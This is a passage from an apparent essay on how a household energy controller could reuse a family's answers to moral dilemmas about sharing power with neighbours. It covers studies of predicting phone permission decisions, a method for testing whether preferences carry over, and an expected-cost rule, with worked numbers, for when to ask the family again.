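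*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later experiment with human victims, found that answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted whether participants would redirect a shock to another person. The difference from the earlier, more pessimistic result may come from the victims, the design or chance. Together, the results suggest that hypothetical answers help predict what a person will really do, but not reliably enough to act on without checking.

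A controller has an advantage over most experiments because it can learn from real decisions in the family's own home. It could base its first estimates on answers to imagined dilemmas and give them less weight as real decisions accumulate. But many of the most important decisions are rare. A family may never have faced a night when a neighbour's health was at risk, so the controller would have to rely on a hypothetical answer.

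### The evidence from phone permissions

Phones have reused people's answers to permission requests for years. When an Android app first asks for something sensitive, such as the user's location, the phone asks the user for permission and applies the same answer to that app's later requests of the same kind. The user may have made the first decision while looking at a map, but the app may make a later request while running in the background.

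In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of predicting people's decisions about permission requests in a field study of 131 people. The usual method applies a person's first decision to later requests. ATheir program also used the context of each request, such as what was on the screen, along with the person's past decisions and behaviour. The program predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly and made about a quarter as many errors as the usual method, so a first decision matched later ones roughly 85% of the time.

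This is the closest anyone has come to measuring reuse in daily life. Like a household controller, a phone interrupts people with frequent requests and has to determine whether a new request is similar enough to an old one to reuse the answer. The result suggests that first answers are often right and that describing the context can remove most of the remaining errors.

Later research has applied the idea to AI agents, which may need to share a user's data with many services while completing a task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a user would allow a piece of data to be shared. People's decisions depended on the context but were fairly consistent within each context, and different people often made the same decisions. The program's predictions were correct about 85% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time when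 made with high confidence. An agent could act on the high-confidence predictions and ask the user about the other cases.

Moral dilemmas may not give results this good. Users often lose little by refusing an app access to a microphone, so many requests have an obvious answer. In a dilemma, every option means giving up something the user cares about. Privacy decisions also mostly affect the person who makes them, whereas much of the harm from a wrong decision about sharing power would fall on the family's neighbours. The neighbours could object to the decision even if the controller had predicted the family's choice perfectly.

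Some privacy choices are also moral choices. Sharing a friend's messages or a child's medical records, for example, can harm someone else. We would probably learn more about moral preferences by studying permissions that involve other people's data than by studying whether people let a flashlight app use their location.

### How to test for transfer

An accuracy of 85% or even 97% doesn't show by itself that a person's preferences carry over. If someone refuses 85% of all requests, a program that always refuses would be right 85% of the time without looking at the context. A test of moral preferences needs a comparison that rules this out. It could work like this:

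1. Collect a person's decisions in several contexts, such as winter nights, summer afternoons and evenings with guests, and repeat some of the questions on other days.
2. Leave out every decision from one context and train the program on the rest.
3. Record the program's predictions for the missing context before showing it any of the answers.
4. Compare its accuracy with a simple guess, such as what most other people choose in the same dilemmas.
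5. Compare it also with the best accuracy that the person's own consistency allows.
6. Repeat the process with a different context left out each time.

Leaving out whole contexts is important because, if the researchers removed decisions at random, the program could train on the family's answer at 2:00 and then be tested on its answer at 2:01. That would test whether the program can fill in gaps within a context, which is useful but much easier than predicting what the family would do in a context missing from the training data.

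Suppose the program is right 78% of the time, the majority guess is right 73% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 86%. We can calculate how much of the available improvement the program achieved:

share of the possible gain = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

= (0.78 − 0.73) ÷ (0.86 − 0.73) ≈ 0.38

The program achieved 38% of the possible gain. Its score of 78% alone makes it look much better than it is, because a program that knew nothing about this person would already score 73%. A perfect score would be an unfairly high standard, given how often people's own answers vary.

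The ceiling should be how often the person gives their usual answer (86% here), because a program can work out that answer from many decisions. The 76% match between two single answers is too low, and using it as the ceiling would make the program in this example appear to predict the person better than is possible. Researchers also have to measure the ceiling on the same dilemmas they use for the test, because consistency varies with difficulty.

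A small test can't reliably detect the 5-point gain in accuracy. With 100 decisions, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points for 1,000 independent decisions. One household might take years to supply 1,000 decisions, so researchers would have to combine results from many households while still predicting each household's decisions separately.

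Researchers should also report results separately for each type of change. A program might predict well when only the quantities differ, but do no better than always guessing the majority choice when someone is to blame for the shortage. Averaging the two results would hide that the controller should reuse answers in the first situation and ask in the second.

### When to ask again

Even an accurate prediction is sometimes wrong, and asking takes people's time. The controller therefore has to compare the harm it would prevent by asking with the trouble it would cause. Let q be the chance that the stored answer is wrong, e the chance that a fresh answer is wrong, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The expected costs are:

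cost of reusing the answer = q × L

cost of asking = (e × L) + the cost of the interruption

Asking is better when the first is larger than the second. Subtracting e × L from both gives the rule:

ask when (q − e) × L is greater than the cost of the interruption

If neither the situation nor the family's preferences have changed, q and e are equal, and asking just once more isn't worth it, however high the stakes.

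Suppose the controller plans to let the bedroom cool by half a degree for an hour, and the family accepted a similar change last week. The controller estimates that q is 0.20 and e is 0.14. A mistake would bother the family about as much as losing 50 cents, and an interruption about as much as losing 20 cents.

(0.20 − 0.14) × €0.50 = €0.03

This is less than 20 cents, so the controller should reuse the answer. Asking would be worthwhile only if the loss were more than about €3.33.

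Now suppose the family once said to keep its own house warm when power is short, but tonight the neighbour who would go without is frail and the temperature is well below freezing. The stored answer came from a less serious situation, so q is 0.30. The family is likely to have a clear view about tonight's choice, so e is only 0.05. The family would regard a mistake as at least as bad as losing €200.

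(0.30 − 0.05) × €200 = €50

The controller should ask, even if it has to wake someone at 3:00 and the family values its sleep at €10. At these probabilities, it should ask whenever the possible loss is above €40.

These calculations assume that each answer is used for only one decision. A question that isn't worth asking for one hour may be worth asking if the controller can reuse the answer all winter. In Chaput's trial, an answer covered about 238 steps on average. If a question saves 3 cents per step and the answer stays equally useful for 238 steps, it saves about €7, far more than the 20-cent cost of the interruption. If the stored answer is wrong, the losses also add up each time the controller reuses it.

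Estimating q takes some care. In the test above, the program's predictions disagreed with the family's fresh answers 22% of the time, but some of those disagreements happened because the family gave an unusual answer. Let a be the chance that the program predicts the family's usual answer. If the family departs from it 14% of the time in every dilemma:

(0.86 × a) + (0.14 × (1 − a)) = 0.78, so a ≈ 0.89

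If the usual answer is the right one, q is about 0.11 and e is 0.14. A single fresh answer would then be slightly less reliable than the program, so asking in every case would make things worse. But if each fresh answer matches what the family wants that night, q is 0.22 and e is zero. We can't tell which is true by counting disagreements. The controller should look for situations where q is high, such as when there is a new kind of option or a new reason to blame someone.

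Putting a number on L is harder still, because it is partly a moral judgement of the kind the controller is meant to learn. The family could help by sorting possible mistakes into a few levels, from trivial to unacceptable, before any dilemma arises. But it shouldn't decide alone, because a mistake may harm the neighbour, and a family that hates being woken could set its controller never to ask. A designer could require the controller to ask whenever someone outside the household faces serious harm.

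When nobody is available to answer, the controller can compare the expected harm from each possible mistake. Suppose the stored answer is to save money, and there is a 20% chance that this is wrong tonight because a child is ill. Leaving the child cold would be as bad as losing €50, and heating the house unnecessarily would waste €2. The expected loss is 0.20 × €50 = €10 for saving money and 0.80 × €2 = €1.60 for heating. The controller should heat the house and ask in the morning, even though the stored answer is probably still right.
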